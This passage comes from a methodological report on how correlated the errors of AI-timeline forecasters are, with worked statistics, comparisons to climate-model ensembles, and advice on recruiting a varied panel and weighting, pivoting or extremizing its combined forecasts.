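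**Effective number.** One forecaster's errors have a variance of 6, and the panel's average error has a variance of 4. The six forecasters are therefore equivalent to 6/4, or 1.5, independent forecasters. The formula for dependent forecasters gives the same answer with the average correlation of 0.6 across all 15 pairs.

The usual way to calculate an interval is to draw questions at random from the table, with replacement, and repeat the calculation thousands of times. About one draw in nine contains only the first two questions or only the last two. The panel's average error doesn't vary in those draws, which makes the effective number infinite. The 95% interval therefore starts at 1.2 and has no upper limit, so four questions are far too few. Kohli used 1,000 items to estimate that nine AI judges were worth 2.18 independent ones, with an interval from 2.07 to 2.31, and found that the estimate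 stabilized after about 200 items.

### A surprise that catches everyone

The main mistake is to attribute a high correlation within a community to membership without checking the correlation between communities. Forecasters from different communities have a correlation of 0.5, so two-thirds of the 0.75 correlation within community A has nothing to do with membership. Someone who studied only community A might call the 0.75 groupthink. If the community error were personal instead, every pair would have a correlation of 0.5, and the six forecasters would be equivalent to 1.7 independent ones, only slightly more than the current 1.5.

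Something similar could easily happen with real AI forecasts, because nearly everyone underestimated progress after it sped up around 2024. A study of only effective altruists over that period would find strongly correlated errors, and so would a study of only superforecasters.

The six forecasters in the example are worth 1.5 independent ones with the common error included, and 3 without it. A study should report both numbers. Someone deciding how far to trust the panel's average needs the 1.5, because an event that surprises everyone makes the average less accurate whoever is on the panel. The 3 is more useful for judging whether the communities are insular.

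Climate scientists have faced the same problem with their models. In *On the Number of Effective Climate Models*, Pennell and Reichler (2010) compared 24 models with the observed climate of 1979–1999 on 35 quantities, such as rainfall and air temperature. The models were equivalent to only three or four independent ones. After removing the pattern of error that all the models shared, the researchers put the effective number at 7.5 by one method and 9 by another. Nine pairs of models still had clearly similar errors, and the models in each pair came from the same research centre or shared code. Dropping six of these models raised the effective number by less than 10%.

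Subtracting the average error tends to make pairs of forecasters look negatively correlated, because the remaining errors must sum to zero on every question. Pennell and Reichler found only a slight effect with 24 models, but the effect is large with six forecasters. In the worked example, the covariance within communities falls from 4.5 to 0.5, and between communities it falls from 3 to −1. The difference between the two stays at 1.5, which is why the shuffling test uses it.

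The outcome also cancels in this subtraction, because a forecaster's error minus the panel's average error equals the forecast minus the panel's average forecast. The organisers could therefore estimate the extra error shared inside communities from questions that are still open, as long as they had many of them. They would need the outcomes to find the constant biases, the common error and the effective number, and to tell which community was at fault. For example, if A's members had been right every time, all the shared error would belong to B.

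### Four tests of one advance

Suppose a community forecasts scores on four benchmarks, and every forecast is too low. If the errors were independent and each was equally likely to be high or low, the chance of all four being low would be (1/2)⁴, or 1/16. This looks like fairly good evidence that the community tends to forecast too low.

The figure is misleading if one advance raised all four scores, as progress in language models did in the XPT. In the extreme case, the four questions amount to a single coin toss and the chance is 1/2. If the errors follow bell curves and each pair of questions has a correlation of 0.5, the chance is 1/5. Adding forecasters doesn't help, because the same advance affects the errors of everyone who answers those four questions.

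Metaculus met this problem when comparing AI systems with professional forecasters. It had asked which of 15 countries would confirm cases of a strain of mpox, and one outbreak could settle most of the answers. It proposed giving each question in a related group of N a weight of

log₂(N + 1) / (N + 1)

Four related benchmarks would then get a weight of 0.46 each and together count as 1.9 questions. Metaculus admits that deciding which questions are related is partly subjective, and recommends committing to the method before seeing the data. For AI, the organisers could group questions by the advance most likely to affect their outcomes, then draw whole groups when they calculate the interval.

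Counting each opinion as a separate data point causes the same overconfidence. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) studied ten AI judges that together provided as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones. A statistical test that counted every vote separately found a significant result in 79% of samples, compared with 52% for a test that counted each judged item once.

### Methods to adapt

Yes-or-no questions need a different method, because everyone's errors on such a question have the same sign. Satopää and colleagues address this with a model that separates bias, information and noise. They assume that an event happens if the sum of all the signals for and against it is positive, and that each forecaster sees some of those signals along with irrelevant ones.

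Predicting whether a fair coin will land heads twice illustrates the difference between information, noise and bias. A forecaster who knows the first toss will say 0% or 50%, and this variation reflects information. Someone who mistakes an unrelated toss for the first one will also say 0% or 50%, but this variation is noise. Someone who wrongly thinks the coin lands heads 60% of the time will say 36% instead of 25%, which is bias.

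The model was built to compare two groups, such as trained and untrained forecasters. It includes the covariance of forecasters' readings of the signals within each group (ρ_A and ρ_B) and between the groups (ρ_AB). Satopää and colleagues had no direct interest in these numbers, but a study of communities could use them to calculate

extra error shared inside communities = (ρ_A + ρ_B)/2 − ρ_AB

The true sum of signals cancels out here too. The result includes shared ignorance as well as shared misreadings, because people who all miss the same signal will make correlated errors.

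The model assumes that events are independent, which fits AI badly. The assumption was reasonable for a geopolitical tournament whose topics ranged from bond yields to Arctic sea ice, and in which forecasts of one event had an average correlation of only 0.12 with forecasts of another. Satopää and colleagues warn that events in a field such as macroeconomics may all depend on one underlying process, and many AI questions are like that.

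Research on AI judges suggests recording narrow ties between forecasters as well as broad ones. In Kohli's panel, the errors of two models from the same company had a correlation of about 0.44, against an average of 0.39 for models from different companies. The three most similar pairs all came from different companies, and a panel of the best model from each company was worth slightly less than the full panel of nine. A closer tie had a larger effect in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, where judges that differed only in their training's random seed had correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, against an average of 0.24 for different models. Climate models from the same centre also stood out. Among human forecasters, the equivalent of these close ties may be writing reports together, rather than both identifying as effective altruists.

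Kohli also shuffled errors among items of similar difficulty, to check whether the judges were just failing on the same hard items. The average correlation after shuffling was 0.06, far below the actual 0.39. A study of forecasters could use this check too, but it tests for any dependence beyond difficulty, so it can't replace shuffling the community labels.

Communities should also be similar in accuracy before anyone compares their correlations, because the mistakes that good judges still make may be mostly ones that everybody makes. In *Smart Alone, Blind Together*, Beaumaster and Schrater (2026) had language models infer what their teammates wanted or believed. The error rate fell from 32% for the weakest models to 11% for the strongest. The chance that three copies of a model all made the same misjudgement fell only from 16% to 9%. If the errors had been independent, it would have fallen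 to almost zero.

None of these methods settles what independence means. *Model dependence in multi-model climate ensembles* (Abramowitz, Herger and colleagues, 2019) found no universally accepted test for it. Some climate researchers trace which models have common ancestors, while others compare the models' output. Ancestry doesn't show how much a common component matters, and two models can produce similar output through different mechanisms or because both are right. A study of forecasters should therefore collect both their affiliations and sources, which correspond to ancestry, and their errors, which correspond to output.

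### Results that would count for or against the claim

The organisers should publish how they will interpret the results before the first question resolves. A difference of 0.1 between the correlations is a reasonable threshold, because raising the correlation among fifty forecasters from 0.3 to 0.4 cuts the effective number of independent forecasters from 3.2 to 2.4.

| Result | Interpretation |
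|---|---|
| The correlation within the community is at least 0.1 higher than between communities, and fewer than 5% of shuffles match the difference | The community shares errors that outsiders avoid, as critics say |
| Both correlations are high and about equal | Agreement is weak evidence, but the community is not the reason |
| Both correlations are low | The claim of correlated errors is wrong, at least for short-range questions |
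| The difference disappears when the comparison covers only people who use different sources | Shared data explain the errors better than friends or worldview |
| The community has a larger constant bias than other groups | Its members share a bias, even if their other errors are independent |
| The interval for the difference includes both zero and 0.1 | The study was too small to decide |

The fourth result would need careful interpretation, since a community may have led its members to choose the same sources. A positive result would apply most directly to questions like those in the study. It would make correlated errors about AGI more plausible but would not measure them.

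### Existing tests and data

Searches of the web and preprint archives found no such test on people who forecast AI. The closest is an exploratory analysis in which Beaumaster and Schrater examined three sets of human judgements. They found that people, like language models, are wrong together more often than they would be if their errors were independent, though the effect is weaker in people.

Even a small rise in shared mistakes could matter. Suppose each forecaster is wrong on 20% of questions, and two forecasters from different communities are both wrong on 10%. If two from the same community were both wrong 1.15 times as often, or on 11.5% of questions, the correlation of their errors would be 0.47 instead of 0.38. That increase of about 0.09 is just short of the 0.1 threshold, and most of the correlation would exist even if the forecasters came from different communities.

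No public dataset combines individual forecasts, many resolved AI questions and a record of who belongs to which community. An analyst could still test the method on public data from the Good Judgment Project, the geopolitical tournament that Satopää and colleagues analysed, using teams in place of communities. *ForecastBench* (2024) collected forecasts from 500 members of the public and 39 superforecasters on 200 general questions. Each person first answered 20 questions chosen at random, so any two people had only two in common on average. That is too few to compare particular pairs, but an analyst could pool all the pairs in a group. The superforecasters later saw each other's answers, so only their first forecasts would be suitable.

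| Source of data | What it offers | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Good Judgment Project | Thousands of forecasters, some in teams, and hundreds of questions | A focus on AI |
| ForecastBench | Individual forecasts by superforecasters and the public | A focus on AI; many questions in common |
| XPT | 169 participants and 38 resolved questions by mid-2025 | Enough AI questions, with only four on test scores |
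| Metaculus AI tournament | 69 resolved questions about AI | Community labels; Prieto scored only the combined forecast |
| LEAP | Over 300 experts and 60 superforecasters who answer AI questions regularly | A record of sources and deference |

LEAP is the best place to start, because its members come from inside and outside the community and some of its questions resolve every year. The Forecasting Research Institute could add to the next survey a short questionnaire about sources, funders and deference, then calculate the correlations between members' errors as questions resolve.

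## How to recruit and combine a more varied panel

Measuring the correlation between forecasters' errors takes years, so an organisation that wants an AI forecast now has to choose its panel without that measurement. It can still recruit people who are likely to make different mistakes, and combine their answers in a way that allows for the mistakes they share.

### Differences that could separate people's errors

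According to Broomell and Budescu, the best forecast to add to a group is one that correlates with the truth and as little as possible with the other forecasts. Accurate forecasts are bound to be somewhat alike, so a recruiter should look for forecasters who make different errors. Six kinds of difference between forecasters might produce such errors.

| Difference | Why errors might differ | When it would not help |
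|---|---|---|
| Information sources | Someone who works from hiring or electricity data avoids any fault in METR's tasks | The sources rise and fall together |
| Methods | Extrapolating a trend and studying past technologies go wrong in different conditions | Everyone adjusts from the same published consensus |
| Prior view of AI | People who expect AGI late notice different obstacles | Both sides trust the same measure of progress |
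| Discipline | A chip engineer or labour economist knows about delays that programmers overlook | All the professions read the same commentary |
| Country | Forecasters abroad see other companies and customers | They rely on reports from the same few American groups |
| Financial stake | People who would gain from early AGI and people who would lose may lean in opposite directions | Everyone's stake favours the same answer |

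Sources and methods affect a forecast directly, while the other four matter mainly by changing which evidence people use and how they read it. A recruiter who can ask only one question should therefore ask what a candidate's forecast is based on. Job titles are a weaker guide, since people in different professions on FRI's LEAP panel gave much the same forecasts.

*Modularity and composite diversity affect the collective gathering of information online* explains why mixing disciplines also helps large panels more than small ones, using the example of a question that any virologist could answer. Suppose one candidate in 50 knows how long it takes to connect a data centre to the electricity grid. A panel of ten has an 18% chance of including such a person, and a panel of 100 an 87% chance. But a plain average of 100 forecasts gives the specialist's forecast a weight of only 1%, so the others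 need to hear the specialist's reasons.

Variety in age, sex or ethnicity is easier to arrange but may change very little. *Demographically diverse crowds are typically not much wiser than homogeneous crowds* finds that small, socially diverse crowds can do better only if social identity predicts people's judgments and has at least a moderate effect on them. If men forecast 2040 on average and women forecast 2041, replacing half of an all-male panel with women moves the panel's average by six months. If all the panelists extrapolate METR's time horizons, they still share any error in that data.

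Age can matter when it determines what people have seen. *Stakeholder diversity matters* (Jones, Santos and colleagues, 2025) studied 210 anglers and fishing guides who had rated bonefish fishing in South Florida from 1975 to 2015. Only people who had fished for more than 30 years could rate the whole period. Random subsets of 66 people came within about 3% of the full group's average, while the least experienced fishers were about 18% away from it. But a random subset will naturally resemble the average of the group it was drawn from. A panel forecasting AI that judged recruits by how close they came to its existing consensus would turn away people with different views, who are the people it most needs.

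### A list that leaned one way

Zershaaneh Qureshi of Convergence Analysis, a research group that plans for different AI scenarios, faced the recruitment problem while reviewing published AI timelines in 2024. Qureshi began with a list of well-known people in the field, then checked whether each had made a prediction in the previous few years and found that many had not. Qureshi then looked for gaps in the demographics and opinions represented, and repeated the process.

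The list leaned heavily towards short timelines. Qureshi was new to AI safety and suspected that the people whose names became familiar fastest were especially worried about AI in the near future. To compensate, Qureshi searched for sceptics and added Robin Hanson, who thought human-level AI was at least a century away.

One reader of the review thought it odd to see Hanson next to leading AI researchers, and warned that the personal predictions still reflected who was known among effective altruists and rationalists. People in those groups are also far more likely to put a number on their beliefs. Of the three prominent sceptics the review discusses, only Hanson had given even a rough date. Even a fair search of published forecasts will therefore miss many sceptics, but a panel can ask people who have never published a number.

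Qureshi's check is worth copying because it takes little effort and needs no scores, but it relies on the reviewer knowing who the sceptics are. It identified Hanson's opinion as missing, but he has argued with rationalists about AI for years and so was already part of the same debate.

### Finding people who would not volunteer

A recruiter can reach people outside AI forecasters' circles by drawing names at random from lists that AI forecasters did not compile, such as the membership of an engineering society, contributors to an energy economics journal or a register of hospital managers. Using several lists keeps the habits of any one profession from dominating the panel. The draw has to be random because organisers who pick names they recognise will bring their own network back in.

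Before sending any reading, the organisers should ask everyone they contact when they expect AGI and how much the subject matters to them. They can then set quotas to include enough people with each prior view. However, quotas have a serious drawback: they can determine the panel's combined forecast. Suppose people who expect AGI early give an average date of 2035 and the rest give 2065. A panel split equally between the two groups averages 2050, while one with four times as many people from the early group averages 2041. The organisers should therefore use quotas only to make sure they hear from each group, report each group's forecast separately, and publish the weights behind any combined figure.

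Pay matters most for people who think AGI is unimportant, since they have no other reason to spend a day forecasting it. A flat fee may attract people who answer without thinking, so part of the payment should depend on how accurately they forecast questions that resolve within months.

Refusals can bias even a random sample. Suppose the organisers invite 1,000 people, half of whom expect AGI early. If 10% of the early believers accept and 4% of the others do, the panel will have 50 early believers and 20 others. With the average dates above, its forecast will be about 2044 instead of 2050. The organisers can correct this by counting each of the 20 two and a half times, provided they record each refusal and ask those who decline for a one-line answer about AGI. The correction fails if the 20 who accepted differ in some other way from the 480 who refused, such as being more interested in technology.

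New recruits will need some background, but a single briefing pack would give them all the same sources. The organisers could write two or three packs based on different evidence and assign them at random.

### When less accurate people improve the average

One objection to recruiting outsiders is that they know less. Superforecasters underestimated AI's recent test scores by more than experts did, and a randomly chosen hospital manager might do worse still. *The Curious Anomaly of Skewed Judgment Distributions and Systematic Error* makes the general point that adding variety may lower the average accuracy of a group's members, which can cancel or outweigh the benefit.

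Whether it does depends on the correlation between the groups. Suppose group A's members have errors with a variance of 1 and group B's have a variance of 1.5. Both groups are large, and the errors inside each have a correlation of 0.6. A large group's average has a variance of the correlation times the individual variance, which is 0.6 for A and 0.9 for B. If c is the correlation between the errors of a member of A and a member of B, an equal mix of the two groups' averages has a variance of

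(0.6 + 0.9 + 2c√1.5) / 4

| Correlation between groups (c) | Variance of A's average | Variance of the equal mix |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.74 |

Adding the less accurate group B to group A cuts the error variance by more than a quarter if B's errors are nearly unrelated to A's. If errors are as correlated between the groups as within them, adding B makes the forecast worse.

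A constant bias in B can also cancel the benefit. If B's forecasts are off by b on average and A has no bias, the mix is off by b/2 on average, which adds b²/4 to its mean squared error. With c at 0.1, the gain of about 0.16 disappears once b exceeds about 0.81. If the standard deviation of A's errors is five years, that is a bias of about four years. A bias in B could help if A is biased in the opposite direction. If A is 0.5 too early and B is 0.81 too late, the mean squared error is 0.85 for A alone and 0.46 for the mix.

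Experimental evidence suggests that people's errors can be less correlated when they use different methods. In *Enhancing the Wisdom of the Crowd With Cognitive-Process Diversity*, Keck and Tang (2020) asked 152 people for the dates of 40 historical events. They randomly assigned people to reason carefully, to answer by intuition within seven seconds, or to answer without particular instructions. The signed errors of two careful reasoners had an average correlation of 0.18, compared with 0.07 for two intuitive guessers and −0.03 for one of each.

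| Crowd | Typical error of one person (years) | Error of the average of 10 | Error of the average of 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful reasoners | 190 | 101 | 88 |
| Intuitive guessers | 203 | 99 | 82 |
| Half of each | 197 | 77 | 52 |

A crowd of ten that mixed intuitive guessers with careful reasoners was more accurate than a crowd of 48 careful reasoners, even though the intuitive guessers were, if anything, slightly less accurate individually. That individual difference could be due to chance, so the experiment does not show how a panel would perform if some members knew much less than others. A seven-second guess is also not a suitable way to forecast AGI. But organisers can create some variety among the people they already have, for example by randomly assigning some to extrapolate trends and others to start from the history of earlier technologies.

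### Private answers and disclosed sources

The forecasts of a varied panel can become more alike as soon as its members start talking. Organisers should therefore collect everyone's forecast and reasons privately before opening a discussion and asking for revised forecasts. If they keep both sets, they can check later which was more accurate.

Anonymity alone doesn't stop panel members from influencing each other. *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly* reports laboratory experiments on a version of the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, see some of the group's answers and then revise their own. They influenced each other substantially even when they knew very little about who had said what, and even on purely logical questions. The group's final accuracy depended heavily on how "tricky" a question was, meaning how likely people were to answer it confidently but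 wrongly. Questions about AGI may well be tricky in this sense. Most of the learning came from people who had said they were undecided, so a panel should let its members say that they don't know.

Each member should list the main sources behind their forecast. Babic, Gaba and colleagues (2025) argue in *Resolute and Correlated Bayesians* that methods that combine only probabilities ignore the evidence behind them, even though quite different evidence can lead to the same group probability.

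*Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2014) uses a coin example to show how much the combined forecast can depend on whether forecasters saw the same evidence. A basket holds a fair coin and a two-headed coin. Somebody picks one at random, and two forecasters each see it land heads once. Each should give a probability of 2/3 that it has two heads. If they watched the same toss, the combined answer is still 2/3. If they watched different tosses, it is 4/5, because a fair coin lands heads twice only a quarter of the time. Nobody can tell from the two forecasts alone which answer is right.

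Disclosure works only if people know where their beliefs came from and are willing to say. Two members who cite different articles may not realise that both are based on the same METR report, so somebody has to trace the articles back to their sources.

### Weighting clusters instead of heads

Once the organisers know who shares sources or colleagues, they can group those people together, average the forecasts within each group, and then average the group results. Suppose a panel has 95 people from group A and five from group B, and the correlation between groups is 0.1. If every person's forecast has equal weight, the panel's average has a variance of 0.56. Giving each group half the weight lowers this to 0.47, although each member of B then has 19 times as much weight as each member of A.

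That influence is also the method's main risk. If the five share a bias of 1, the mean squared error rises to 0.72 when the organisers weight each cluster equally but stays at 0.56 when they weight each forecaster equally. The result also depends on where the organisers draw the cluster boundaries. If they split A into two clusters, its share of the weight rises from a half to two-thirds. They should fix the clusters before seeing any forecasts and show how the result changes under other reasonable groupings.

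Equal weights are a sensible default when nobody knows the true correlations. With large groups and a correlation of 0.1 between them, the best weight for B is 38%, and using it instead of 50% lowers the variance only from 0.44 to 0.42.

Common ways of handling extreme forecasts can remove the variety that recruitment added. A trimmed average drops the highest and lowest forecasts, often a tenth at each end. If outsiders make up a tenth of a panel and give the latest dates, this trimming removes all their forecasts. In *Regularized Ensemble Forecasting for Learning Weights from Historical and Current Forecasts*, Su, Guo and Zhang (2026) caution that someone far from the consensus may have valuable private information, and recommend also considering past performance.

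### Asking people what the others will say

In *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared* (2019), Asa Palley and Jack Soll propose asking each person for their own best estimate and for a guess at the average of everyone else's estimates. The difference between the average estimate and the average guess helps separate what everyone knows from what people know privately. The method works without past scores or knowledge of who belongs to which cluster.

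Suppose AGI will arrive in 2030, but all the forecasters have read a report that suggests 2040. Each forecaster also has some private evidence, which on average points to 2030, and gives it the same weight as the report, so their average estimate is 2035. When a forecaster guesses what the others will say, she knows they have read the report but can't see their private evidence. Her best guess is that their evidence points to her own estimate, so she expects them to land halfway between that estimate and 2040. The forecasters' guesses about each other therefore average 2037.5, which is closer to the report's date than the average of their own estimates.

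The "minimal pivot" moves the average estimate away from the average guess by the distance between them:

2035 + (2035 − 2037.5) = 2032.5

In *Neutral Pivoting*, Rilling (2024) proposes moving twice as far as the minimal pivot, which in this example gives exactly 2030. Under the method's assumptions, this is the largest correction that never gives a large crowd a higher expected squared error than the simple average. It beat the simple average in all 12 experiments Rilling analysed. For grocery prices, the typical error was 8.9 with the simple average, 8.3 with the minimal pivot and 7.8 with the neutral pivot.

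The method can't help if nobody has private evidence, because the estimates and guesses will both equal the shared report. It also does nothing if everyone can look up the group's average, as they can on a public forecasting site. It is unreliable with about five people. Rilling found less benefit when all the informed people shared the same extra insight. In coin experiments by Palley and Soll, the minimal pivot worked best for probabilities near 50% and less well near 0 or 100%, so it is a poor choice for estimating the chance of human extinction.

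Members of a varied panel may also hold mistaken stereotypes of each other. Suppose the average estimate for AGI is 2040, but sceptics think the other members expect it sooner than they really do, which lowers the panel's average guess of that estimate to 2035. The minimal pivot then gives 2045 and the larger one 2050, although nobody has offered evidence for a later date. Before using the method for AGI, organisers should test it on questions that resolve soon. LEAP already asks its members to predict each other's votes on some questions, so it could easily add such a test.

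### Forecasters with short records

Once some questions have resolved, the organisers can start to weight members by their errors. The weights that minimise the variance of the combined forecast's error depend on how each pair of members' errors vary together, but a panel of 50 has 1,225 pairs, too many to estimate reliably from a few dozen resolved questions.

Bad estimates of the correlations between forecasters can make a combined forecast worse than having no estimates. Suppose errors have a correlation of 0.6 both within and between groups A and B, and B's average error is always about 1.22 times A's. The variance-minimising formula gives A a weight of 5.45 and B a weight of −4.45, which should make the errors cancel completely. But if the correlation between the groups is really 0.55, the combined forecast has a variance of 3.0, five times that of A alone. *When Does Combining Software-Effort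 Estimates Help?* (2026) likewise warns that negative weights can cancel shared errors but can also be unstable. In *Forecast combination under temporal constraints* (2026), estimating the correlations between just four experts on electricity prices made the combined forecasts less accurate.

*A Heuristic for Combining Correlated Experts When There Are Few Data* proposes estimating each expert's accuracy separately but using one correlation for every pair, so a panel of 50 needs 51 estimates instead of 1,275. The method did better than the alternatives on macroeconomic and experimental forecasts with short histories.

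The heuristic suits a panel whose members' errors are all about equally correlated, but not a deliberately mixed one. Take 50 people from A and 50 from B, with a correlation of 0.6 within each group and 0.1 between them. The average over all pairs is about 0.35. With that single figure, the variance-minimising formula gives every member of B a negative weight, because it treats them as less accurate copies of A. An organiser who replaced negative weights with zero would drop all of B, and the variance would go back up from 0.44 to 0.60. Applying the heuristic within each group and then averaging the two results would be better.

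A panel that lasts long enough can combine its forecasts better by accounting for the correlation between them. *Bayesian combination of correlated subjective probability estimates* (Trick, Jäkel and Rothkopf, 2026) does this with a model that estimates each forecaster's skill and each question's difficulty, so it doesn't need a separate correlation estimate for every pair of forecasters. On 180 questions answered by 85 people, the model was more accurate than similar methods that assume independence, which were overconfident.

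### Pushing averages towards 0 or 1

Organisers who combine probabilities often "extremize" the average, moving it closer to 0 or 100%. *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (2014) gives the main justification. Each forecaster is cautious because they know only part of the evidence, but the group knows more than any member. In the coin example, extremizing turns two forecasts of 2/3 into 4/5.

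That reasoning fails when everyone has the same evidence, because the group then knows no more than each member. One simple way to make a combined forecast more extreme is to square the odds. If ten forecasters each give AGI by 2035 an 80% chance, squaring turns their odds of 4 to 1 into 16 to 1, or 94%. This could be reasonable if they had ten separate sources. If all ten relied on one report, the combined forecast should stay at 80%, and squaring the odds would wrongly cut the chance of no AGI by 2035 from 20% to 6%. Satopää and colleagues therefore suggest simply averaging forecasts from people who work closely together, and making the combined forecast more extreme when people study separate sources.

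*Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends extremizing and reports good results on Metaculus data. But the right amount depends on how much information the forecasters share, so an adjustment that works across Metaculus's many subjects may be too strong for AI forecasters who all use METR's measurements.

Squaring the odds is also a problem for rare events, because it turns a 2% chance of catastrophe into about 1 in 2,400. *Extremizing and Antiextremizing in Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* argues for starting from the base rate, or how often such events normally happen, instead of 50%. If the base rate is 0.1% and several people with separate evidence have each moved up to 2%, their combined estimate should be above 2%. In the same study, a method that learns from data when to adjust an average made it less extreme in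 18% to 73% of cases, depending on the dataset. This happened much more often when the forecasts fell on both sides of the base rate, as they might on a panel recruited for its disagreements.
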